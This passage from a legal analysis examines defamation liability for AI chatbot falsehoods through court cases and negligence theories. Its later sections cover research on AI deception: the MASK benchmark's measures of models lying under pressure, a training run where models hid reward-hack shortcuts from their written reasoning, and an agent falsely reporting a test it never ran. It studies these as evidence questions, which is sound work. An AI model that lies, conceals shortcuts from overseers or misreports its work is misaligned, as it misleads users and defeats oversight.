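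Some invented statements look like summaries. The Munich overviews and the overview about the Sydney illustrator combined true statements about different people into a false statement about one person. A link beside the text does not prove that the claim came from the linked page. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that models sometimes attribute made-up answers to real sources, or make up the sources. A reader has to open the page and check whether the claim is there. This works when the system searched the web before answering. When a model answers from its training alone, there may be no record of what the sentence was based on, and a provider that says it only repeated someone else should have to identify that person.

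### What a warning changes

A provider that can't deny authorship may still argue that it asserted nothing. Under *Milkovich*, defamation requires a statement that implies a provable fact, and readers judge that from context. A user who has seen "this chatbot can make mistakes" arguably knows he is reading a guess. A Georgia court accepted warnings as a defence in *Walters v. OpenAI*, while a Delaware court refused to weigh them at an early stage of a suit by Robby Starbuck.

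The usual reply to the warned-reader argument is that companies sell these products as sources of answers. Google made a version of the argument in Munich, where its lawyers said that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker normally remains liable even if research would show the statement to be false. They relied on German press cases about people who read only the front page, in which a publisher is liable for a complete claim in a headline whatever the article inside explains. The overview was also complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it.

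The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. This argument is good but not conclusive, because an imperfect summary can still save time for someone who plans to check the important parts. It is more convincing for a search like the one in this case, where a customer wants to know quickly whether a shop is honest.

In Hamm, Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. The judges found no basis for this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They reasoned that the company would otherwise hardly have installed a chatbot to talk to its customers. The judges cited no research, but Sadeddine and colleagues refer to studies of people relying too heavily on language models. Users may become more sceptical with experience, so courts should not treat the question as permanently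 settled.

A general warning removes very little of the damage, because a user who believes the warning may still believe the accusation. Suppose a chatbot is right about 95% of the criminal convictions it reports. An employer who knows this should think it 95% likely that the accountant is a convicted thief. If another applicant were equally good, she would probably reject the accountant even if she thought the likelihood was only 20%.

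A warning should count for more against the user than against the person defamed. The user can decide how far to rely on an answer, and a clear warning may make relying on it unreasonable. The bank's disclaimer in *Hedley Byrne* defeated a claim by someone who had relied on its statement. The defamed accountant has made no such choice and may never have seen the chatbot, so the warning matters to his claim only if it changes what other people believe.

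The effect of a warning depends partly on where it appears. Few users read terms of service, and a sentence inside the answer is harder to miss than small print below it. PPC Land reports that Google relied in the Munich case on a label marking the overview as AI-generated, but the judgment records only the argument about users' general knowledge and the links. It therefore doesn't settle what effect a prominent warning of error would have had. "Generated by AI" describes how a text was produced, and many readers won't take it to mean that the text may be false.

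A disclaimer's effect also depends on its wording. A warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes", which is true of every encyclopaedia, doesn't show the reader which sentence to doubt. A warning such as "I found no court record of this conviction" identifies the doubtful claim and might well stop an employer from acting on it. But a provider whose system can produce that warning would have trouble explaining why the system made the accusation at all.

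A warning must also come before the user acts. He has probably forgotten one he accepted when he opened his account a year ago, and he soon stops noticing one that appears under every answer, right or wrong. For statement B, the shop could have its chatbot answer refund questions with the written policy and a note that only the policy is binding. A customer who ignored that would have a weak case. Linking to the policy may not be enough, since Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule and the airline still lost.

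## Fault when a machine composed the words

Even if a chatbot's answer counts as the provider's own statement, someone who sues over it in the United States must usually prove fault, which depends on what somebody knew or should have known about it. When a newspaper prints a libel, a reporter wrote the sentence and an editor approved it, so lawyers can ask both what they believed. Nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. The company's staff made their decisions about training data, tests and filters months earlier, and probably never thought about the person the answer defames.

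*Sullivan* makes this harder because it requires a guilty state of mind in the people responsible for the publication, and when a machine composed the words, it is unclear who those people are. In *The Defamation Machine*, the law professor James Grimmelmann asks whether doctrines of knowledge that judges created for humans make sense for a computer system. He adds that lawyers need not accept the philosophers' answers, since the law has long treated companies as persons.

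### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit in which the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, accused Washington State's attorney general of harassing it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave the chatbot a link to the document, and it replied that it couldn't read the link. After several more tries, it produced a summary anyway, in which the suit accused the foundation's treasurer, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. Walters is a radio host, and the model had invented the accusation. Riehl already had a copy of the complaint, and within an hour and a half he knew the summary was wrong.

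Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent grounds for the ruling.

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the document and that its knowledge stopped at a date before the lawsuit began. He had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, and he knew from experience that the chatbot could give "flat-out fictional responses". He also admitted that he hadn't believed the answer. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, had urged the judge to consider also that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and that the chatbot had contradicted its own statements about its limits. Their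 point is stronger for ordinary users than for Riehl, because an employer who looks up a job applicant, for example, has no court complaint to compare with the answer.

The second ground was fault. Georgia measures a publisher's care against the skill and experience normal in its profession. Walters offered no evidence of what that standard required of an AI company, or that OpenAI had fallen below it. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not contest this. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman quotes the judge's answer that such a rule would amount to strict liability, because anyone operating a language model would be liable for its every mistake, however much care they took.

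Cason also found that Walters, whose show drew 1.2 million listeners per quarter-hour, was a public figure on gun rights. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false.

Knowing a chatbot's error rate doesn't amount to actual malice. Suppose a provider knows that one in a thousand of its chatbot's answers about named people contains a false accusation. If the chatbot gives a million such answers, the provider can expect about a thousand of them to contain one.

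- Expected number of false accusations: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000
- Chance that any particular answer contains one: 0.1%

The provider can be practically certain that it will defame somebody, yet have almost no reason to doubt any given answer, and *St. Amant* requires serious doubts about the statement in dispute. Carmakers likewise know that some of their cars will kill people, but courts don't treat those deaths as deliberate. They consider whether the cars could reasonably have been safer. Cason's reasoning leaves room for courts to consider the same question about chatbots. A company may be careless if it tolerates a rate of error that it could cheaply reduce, but Walters gave her no evidence of such carelessness.

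The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that the answer had done him no harm, which also defeated any presumption of harm. He couldn't recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, complained to Google before he sued. The facts in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) come from his court complaint, which a Delaware judge must accept as true at this stage. In December 2023 he learned that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a notorious white supremacist and would, on request, argue for Starbuck's execution. He protested on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He protested again in February 2024. Two days later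 the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, that month. On 31 July and 12 August 2025, Starbuck sent written notices that reached Google's legal department.

Starbuck sued over 22 answers that Google's AI products gave between 14 August and 17 October 2025, all after the second notice. Four said he was at the January 6 Capitol riot. Others reported accusations of rape, a restraining order, abuse of a nonexistent ex-wife, and a guilty plea after he shot a man in the leg. One accused him of falsely claiming to have served in the military, a lie that Xavier Alvarez did tell. Starbuck also alleges that the model invented its sources. Google did not argue that any of the answers were true.

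Two of his most striking allegations rest on the AI's own output. It allegedly generated statements that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disliked. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that he is demanding $15 million and that Google publicly replied that his claims mostly concerned Bard errors it had dealt with in 2023. In court, Google said that he had misused its tools to provoke the answers and could not name one person they had misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

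On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit. Almost every step in her opinion depends on Delaware's low standard for a complaint. A plaintiff there needs only a claim on which recovery is "reasonably conceivable", which is close to merely possible, while federal courts require a plausible claim.

Google objected that Starbuck called its AI a habitual liar and then asked the court to believe what the AI said about the 2.8 million users. Adams answered that she could not assume the AI never told the truth. The system might have tracked its users and counted them correctly, so she could infer that some of them had received the 22 answers. She treated the confession the same way. If it was accurate, Google had defamed Starbuck on purpose, and she would not rule that out before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. She didn't have to decide whether a model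 can report reliably on its own design, which is a question of proof.

The notices matter more than the confession. Adams did not know what they contained, because neither side had given her copies. She reasoned that the notices might have identified the same falsehoods, and that the people who police the AI's answers might have read them and done nothing. Google argued that a letter to its lawyers doesn't prove what its engineers knew. Adams agreed that Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice in the people responsible, but with so little case law on AI, she could not rule out that they included the legal department.

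Adams left most of the new legal questions open. Google had accepted, for this motion only, that an AI's answer can be defamatory, and it argued about publication, actual malice and damages but not Section 230. Adams put off deciding what effect disclaimers have because the complaint didn't mention them. She distinguished *Walters* mainly because Cason had ruled after discovery, but also because Delaware doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement. The ruling therefore establishes very little about fault, except that in Delaware a public figure who says he notified the company can reach the stage of demanding its internal records. Those records could still help a plaintiff considerably, because they may show who read his letters.

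### A private plaintiff

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a simpler case. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers explained that they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. In its complaint, filed in March 2025, Wolf River also alleges that Google's AI Overviews cited numerous sources for the claim, none of which contained it.

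In *Walters*, the only known reader disbelieved the answer and the plaintiff lost nothing. Wolf River can point to a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the company's chief executive told him the story was false. The company estimated its 2024 loss at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In a 2026 post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, Eugene Volokh calls the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River has evidence of such losses and is apparently not a public figure. If Wolf River is not a public figure, it has to prove only negligence, as Today's General Counsel's *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations* explains.

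The court has not reached that question. Google tried to move the suit to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts. Google had 30 days to act after receiving a letter that put the loss at $24.7 million, and it took almost three months.

The accountant in statement A, whom a chatbot falsely calls a convicted thief, resembles Wolf River more than Walters or Starbuck. He is a private person, so negligence would usually be enough for him to recover his actual losses. The theories below differ in what he would have to prove about the provider.

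### Knowledge after notice

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh tentatively argued that a company might show actual malice if somebody told it about a particular falsehood and it refused to act. In practice, companies would need a "notice-and-blocking" system, loosely like the one that makes websites remove pirated material when the copyright owner complains.

Suppose a client tells the accountant about the false conviction, and he writes to the provider, enclosing a court certificate that he has no record. If the provider does nothing and the chatbot repeats the claim to someone else, the people who handled his letter knew it was false before that user read it. A newspaper has usually sold its copies by the time a complaint arrives, but a chatbot publishes the claim anew each time it answers, so a complaint about one answer can inform the provider before the next. The accountant could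 then also seek punitive damages, and a politician in his position could win.

The most serious objection is that providers can't judge millions of complaints, so they would block whatever anyone complained about, as has happened with copyright notices. A politician convicted of a crime could deny the conviction and have it blocked, depriving users of true information. But a bare denial doesn't prove knowledge of falsity, as the judge held in Trump's suit over the Epstein letter, so a provider with a reliable source could safely refuse. If it can find no source, it loses little by blocking the claim. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh gives the example of an invented quotation attributed to a respected medical source, which he thinks a company could block fairly easily after notice.

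Blocking an accusation may be harder than blocking a quotation, because a model can word the same accusation in countless ways. The crude solution is to block the name. Musser and colleagues cite a December 2024 news report that certain names made ChatGPT halt. Such a filter also stops the chatbot from discussing anyone else with that name. A provider could instead have a second model check answers about the accountant for this accusation. If the provider made a real effort and the claim still got through, it would hardly have been reckless, because under this theory a provider is at fault only if it refuses to try.

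Notice would also be more useful if it led to a correction. A newspaper that prints a correction can't be sure the same readers will see it, but a provider that keeps its users' conversations could, in principle, find those who received the false claim and tell them. Searching private conversations would raise privacy problems, but a short message to the employer who rejected the accountant would help the accountant more than changing the model without telling the employer.

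Under this theory, he has no remedy for the first answer, or for any later one he never hears about. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a chatbot's answer may not tell him why. A company might also send complaints to an office with no power to act on them, so that nobody responsible learns of them. If it did so deliberately, the rule against shutting one's eyes to the facts should apply.

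### Negligent design

A person who never complained can still argue that the provider built its chatbot carelessly. Volokh compares this claim to a suit over a badly designed product. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, make the same comparison, because a language model doesn't research a topic before publication as a journalist should. They would require designers to choose training material with reasonable care, filter and test for defamatory answers, and update the system as problems appear, and a warning would not excuse a careless design.

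American courts often judge carelessness by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a provider could make its chatbot withhold any accusation of crime for which the software finds no source. The check costs $3 million a year and prevents 2,000 false accusations, which would have done $4,000 of harm each on average. The expected harm is $8 million, so leaving out the check is negligent. But the burden includes lost benefits as well as money. If the check also suppressed true warnings worth $6 million to users, the total burden would be $9 million and leaving it out would be reasonable.

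For statement A, the accountant would argue that a chatbot should not report a conviction without finding a record of it. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh suggests a similar precaution, checking that any quotation in an answer exists in the training data. The accountant would also have to prove that the check would have stopped this answer and that the answer harmed him. He would probably need an expert and the provider's records to prove the first point.

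Goldman doubts that courts can apply this standard fairly. If they measure care by what the industry normally does, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets its own standard and will always meet it, while smaller firms may not. Hand's 1932 decision about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm offers a good answer. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and neither did most others. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This answer is weaker in a state like Georgia, where the test for publishers refers to the normal skill of the profession. Even there, evidence from an independent engineer would have given Walters a better chance than no evidence.

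In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh thinks that perhaps the best argument for giving AI companies immunity is that their products offer a valuable first attempt at research, which users can then check. An unreliable lead can help a journalist who means to investigate it. But a chatbot can offer a lead without asserting that someone committed a crime, for example by suggesting that the user search the court records. Designing chatbots to offer such leads without inventing convictions would lose very little of the benefit.

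*"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, acknowledges that once courts allow any libel claims over AI output, many more will follow, sound or not. AEI (2025) welcomes *Walters* partly because it rewards companies that warn users and invest in reducing errors. AEI also argues that if a journalist repeats a chatbot's libel, the victim has a better chance of winning against the journalist's newspaper. That helps only when a newspaper has repeated the libel, whereas Wolf River's customers read the claim about the company on Google and cancelled.

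### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin think current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, so any rule that depends on intention might let companies escape liability by replacing people with software. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires knowledge or recklessness from a human speaker, they would have courts hold the people who design and deploy the program to a standard of reasonable care.

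This would change little for the accountant, who needs to prove only negligence anyway. If statement A concerned a senator, *Sullivan* would require her to prove actual malice. Ayres and Balkin would let her win by proving unreasonable design instead, so she would have an easier case against a chatbot than against a newspaper that printed the same sentence.

They justify the difference by the purpose of the actual malice rule, which is to keep fear of liability for honest mistakes from silencing people. An AI program, they argue, has neither political liberty nor fears. But its provider can fear liability, and a company facing negligence suits from politicians might train its model to avoid saying anything critical about them. Voters would then lose true information along with the false. Musser and colleagues, who also favour liability for careless design, argue that the fault requirement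 protects the public's interest in these tools as well as the companies'.

Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' rights don't justify a higher standard, because courts don't protect a malicious libel just because some people want to hear it. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because *Sullivan* protects careless errors so that true criticism survives, and the public benefits from true criticism whoever or whatever composes it. Their proposal is more convincing for private people, for whom the Supreme Court already allows a standard of reasonable care. For public figures, the Court would have to accept that its rule for critics of officials does not extend to companies whose software composes the criticism.

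Gervais and Nay (2026) doubt the premise that AI has no intentions. In *The Phantom Agent*, they cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Inventing a price to get a discount might count as intentional, but inventing a criminal conviction probably would not, since the model gains nothing by it. Gervais and Nay still want to attribute the conduct to people and companies, and see no need to make AI systems legal persons. Delaware may try something close to legal personhood for AI. Less than two weeks before the Starbuck ruling, officials there proposed a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously (Claims Journal, 2026). If such a firm published a libel, there might be no human manager whose knowledge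 a court could examine, so an objective standard would be much more useful.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the accountant would win by proving that the statement was false and damaging, without an expert on the design of language models. American law mostly rules out strict liability here. *Gertz* forbids liability without fault at least where a publication concerns a public matter. Volokh writes on The Volokh Conspiracy that a company could be strictly liable on purely private matters, but almost every state requires negligence there too.

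Cason's objection, that a developer could not operate a language model at all under such a rule, depends on numbers. The expected cost of liability for each answer is

error rate × average harm

If one answer in a thousand about a named person contained a false accusation, and each accusation did $4,000 of harm, the harm would average $4 an answer, far more than users pay. At one in a million, it would average 0.4 cents. The true average is probably lower than either figure suggests, because many false accusations reach only one curious user and have no effect. Strict liability therefore need not force a provider to shut down its chatbot, but it would push the provider to refuse questions about people whenever the model's answer was uncertain. That may be the right result when the question is about an obscure accountant, but it would be worse for a user who wants to know whether a builder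 has a history of fraud.

Supporters of strict liability can use Justice White's argument that a publisher chooses to take the risk and its victim doesn't. A provider can also insure itself and spread the cost over all its users, which the accountant can't do. But a careful company would pay as much for an unavoidable error as a careless company would, and people would have a reason to look for false statements about themselves. Requiring real harm would limit that incentive. English law still starts from strict liability, but under the Defamation Act 2013 a statement is not defamatory unless it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to the claimant's reputation. An answer that only the accountant's friend saw would probably fail that test, while one that made him lose a job might pass.

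Courts can also require proof of fault for damages but not for an order to stop the false statement. The Munich order against Google required no such proof and included no damages. This approach suits machines fairly well, because the accountant mainly wants the chatbot to stop calling him a thief. A court could order the provider to stop it whatever its staff knew, and award him lost earnings only if he proved that somebody was careless. American courts would find this approach difficult to adopt, since they are reluctant to forbid future speech, even when a jury has already found it false.

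## How one could prove that a model lied or was careless

If nobody at a company knew about a false answer, a plaintiff might instead try to show that the model had the truth available and stated the opposite, which resembles a lie. Or she might try to show that it guessed where a better-built model would have admitted ignorance, which suggests that its developer was careless. Researchers can measure both tendencies, but they designed their tests to compare models, while a court usually has to judge a single answer.

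Proof that a model lied would not establish that its provider lied, because courts look for guilty knowledge in people. It could still help a plaintiff argue that the product was badly designed, or show what the provider's staff learned from their own tests.

### Whether a model can lie

Rehak argues that AI systems cannot lie, manipulate people strategically, or even talk careless nonsense, because all of these require motives and some idea of the listener's mind, whereas a model's design and data fully determine its output. If he is right, a court should ignore the model's supposed state of mind and look only at the company.

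His description of how models work doesn't settle whether they store and use facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Paris as the capital of France and also gives directions to Paris when asked how to get from the south of France to the capital. The paper calls information that a model uses this consistently a belief, and leaves open whether it is a belief in the human sense. Lawyers should find this approach familiar, since courts decide what a company knew even though a company has no mind either.

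Let S be what the model states, B its belief and T the truth. The definitions are then

- lying: S ≠ B, and the speaker intends the listener to believe S
- inaccuracy: B ≠ T

To find out what a model believes about a fact, researchers can ask it when nothing in the conversation gives it a reason to lie. A lie contradicts what the model believes, so a model can be honest when it states a false belief, and it can't lie about a subject on which it has no belief.

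### The MASK benchmark

MASK contains 1,500 test cases, each about a fact that anyone can verify, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. For each case, people wrote a "pressure prompt" that puts the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. The researchers then ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. A second language model identifies which version of the fact the model gives in each answer, and an ordinary program compares the results. The automatic verdict matched the researchers' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples.

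In a test of 30 models, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, but models often avoided the question, which did not count as lying. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A provider therefore can't use high scores on knowledge tests to prove that its model is honest.

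Those models date from early 2025 or before, and some newer ones do much better. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.7%, but Meta's Code World Model, a model for programming, scored about 45%. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran MASK on 12 models and also had them play a game in which one player is secretly an impostor. GPT-5 scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model as the impostor. The study doesn't claim that MASK predicts skill at deception in the game, so a good score is weak evidence that a model won't deceive people in other settings.

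MASK also doesn't measure intent. The researchers wrote prompts in which a false answer would plausibly deceive somebody, and treated that as enough. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure used in the prompts. In one, the operator privately gives the model the true facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. In a real case of this kind, the operator would be the obvious person to sue, and courts already have ways to establish a human operator's intent.

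Another kind of prompt asks the model to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. It can be unclear whether a model that does so is asserting the falsehood. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a study of an automated lie detector, gives the example of a draft that said George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter. The detector counted the model's continuation as asserting the claim, but MASK's judge did not. The judge's verdict seems better, because a ghostwriter who extends a client's draft does not normally vouch for what is in it. MASK also leaves out omissions, so it would not count the lender's chatbot in statement C as lying, though the chatbot never mentions that its loan is the most expensive.

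The method may be more useful in court than the scores. In statement A, where a chatbot invents a conviction for theft, the accountant's expert could ask the same model several times, in neutral words, whether he has a criminal record. If it always answered no, the accusation would contradict the model's other answers. The answers would more likely vary, which would suggest that the model had no belief and was guessing. The detector in *Just Ask Jev* automates a similar comparison. Given one lie and one other answer from a small model, it ranked the lie as more suspicious about 95% of the time or more, depending on the type of question. An expert would need the version of the model that gave the original answer, which the provider may not have kept.

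### When guessing beats "I don't know"

If the accusation was a guess, the plaintiff's next step is to argue that the developer should have trained the model to guess less. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives only partial credit. They propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for errors to match. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If t is the required confidence, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect to score

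p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. The table shows the result for a model that is 60% sure of a date.

| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it guesses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

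(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

The first row is ordinary grading, under which a model scores best by stating the date as though it knew it. Training can also make a model worse at judging its own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers. They warn that models may lose this match afterwards.

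The penalty for an error could in principle reflect the harm it does. If a false report of a conviction does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, the chatbot should report a conviction only when it is more than 99% sure. Kalai and colleagues think that penalties based on real harm are impractical for general tests, because the harm varies with the use. A developer could still set a high threshold for one dangerous category, such as accusations of crime. Someone at the company decides how much guessing to tolerate, and a court can judge whether that decision was reasonable without asking what the model believed.

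### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests recall with 6,000 questions in six fields, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources. The firm, which evaluates AI models independently, reports a "hallucination rate" for each one:

wrong answers ÷ all questions the model failed to answer correctly

The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. In its later standings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the best overall score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 67%. Neither is among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, which are 1%, 12% and 13%.

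These figures differ from the share of a model's answers that are false, and a model with a lower hallucination rate can have a larger share of false answers. Suppose one model answers 60% of the questions correctly, answers 20% wrongly and declines the rest. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and a quarter of the answers it gives are false. A second model answers 20% correctly, answers 20% wrongly and declines 60%. Its hallucination rate is only 25%, but half of the answers it gives are false. Users therefore have more reason to distrust the second model's answers, even though it says "I don't know" more often.

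Differences between models still matter for negligence. If two models have about the same amount of knowledge but one guesses far less often, the technology doesn't make frequent guessing unavoidable. Mark Walters had no such comparison to counter the testimony of OpenAI's expert. A plaintiff with one could at least challenge a company's claim to lead the industry. The comparison would also help in a state that measures care by the industry's normal skill, since the models that guess less are part of that industry.

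A low rate doesn't prove that a provider was careful. MiniCPM5-1B, which had the 1% rate, is a tiny model, and a model can get a very low rate simply by declining to answer nearly every question. A provider with a high rate could reply that its model knows more and that users want its best guess. That reply is reasonable for trivia questions but weak for questions about criminal records. The test also measures a model's recall, and a product that looks up court records may be far more reliable than the model inside it.

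Providers' own figures need similar care. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but that afternoon OpenAI changed it to 2% and lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. That may well be true, but an expert who cites such a figure should have to explain which questions the provider used and what it counted as an error.

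### Evidence about a single answer

Average rates can show that a provider tolerated too much guessing, but they can't show what happened in one conversation. Four kinds of evidence might, though some are much more reliable than others.

Logs are the most reliable evidence because ordinary software writes them, regardless of what the model later claims. A log can show which commands an agent ran, which files it opened and what results came back, and this proves whether a statement about the agent's own work was false. To show that the model had the truth available, an expert also needs the exact text the model was working from when it wrote the statement. Software for long tasks often shortens the earlier history to save space, and may have cut the relevant line by then. The company normally holds both records, so the plaintiff depends on it to keep them and hand them over.

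Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning can look like a confession, as when a model writes that it doesn't know a figure and will make one up. But training can remove the confession without removing the conduct, as Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process could see the model's written reasoning and so put direct pressure on it. Google studied how this affected "reward hacks", which are shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task.

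During the training run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the change.

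An admission in written reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than silence. Even at the end of Google's run, nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its reasoning, which was therefore still worth reading. But a provider could not clear its model by showing that the reasoning contained no sign of deceit. If a provider deliberately trained a model to leave incriminating words out of its reasoning, a court might compare the provider to a manager who tells staff never to put problems in writing. The court might then apply the rule against deliberately avoiding knowledge of the facts.

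Written reasoning may also become less complete. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique for working outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that this technique could make written reasoning harder to rely on, but that nobody had reported such a problem with Astra in practice.

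An internal probe is a small program that learns to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers inside a model as it works rather than from the model's words. Related research suggests that these numbers carry information about honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes adjusting them in Llama-3.3-70B, which raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest where the model knew the facts or had received them in its instructions. However, changing a model's general behaviour is easier than establishing what it believed when it wrote a particular sentence.

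A probe's verdict also depends on how common lies are. Suppose a probe flags 95% of lies and 5% of honest errors. The chance that a flagged falsehood is a lie is

0.95 × L ÷ (0.95 × L + 0.05 × (1 − L))

where L is the share of false statements that are lies. If L is 20%, the chance is about 83%, which would satisfy the ordinary civil standard. If L is 1%, it is only 16%, and the same flag from the same probe proves very little. Nobody can give a court a reliable value of L for ordinary conversations, because researchers mostly measure lying under pressure that they have created.

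Probes may therefore be better evidence about the provider than about the model. If a provider runs a probe on every answer, sees that it marks an accusation as doubtful and shows users the accusation anyway, the provider has ignored a warning about that particular statement. This is closer to the serious doubts that American defamation law requires than knowledge of an average error rate would be. A plaintiff would still have to show that a responsible person knew about the warnings. The risk of liability gives providers a reason not to install probes, unless courts also treat failing to use a cheap and effective one as careless.

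The model's own account is the weakest of the four. Using a prompt meant to remove the pressure, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been honest. Its replies agreed with their verdict in 83.6% of the cases they had marked as clearly honest or dishonest. That rate is high, but the model could have reread its answer and compared it with what it knew, much as an outside reader could, so its reply doesn't necessarily reveal why it wrote the answer.

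Accounts of a model's general character or design deserve even less trust. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of traits. It found that hallucination undermined the models' claims to precision, and it cautions against treating the ratings as neutral measurements. Robby Starbuck says Google's AI confessed that its makers had engineered a bias. Such a confession has a further problem, because a model may have no information about its makers' motives. It might justify looking at Google's internal records, but it can't replace them.

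### Statement D

In statement D, an AI agent tells its user that it ran a software test, but its log has no record of one. This proves the statement false if the log covers every tool the agent could have used. It is harder to establish whether the agent had the information that no test was run when it wrote its report. An expert would check whether the log was in the text the model was working from. She could also restore the session to the moment before the report and ask the agent, in neutral terms, which tests it had run. If it consistently answered "none" but then told the user that it had run one, the report would meet the first half of the MASK definition.

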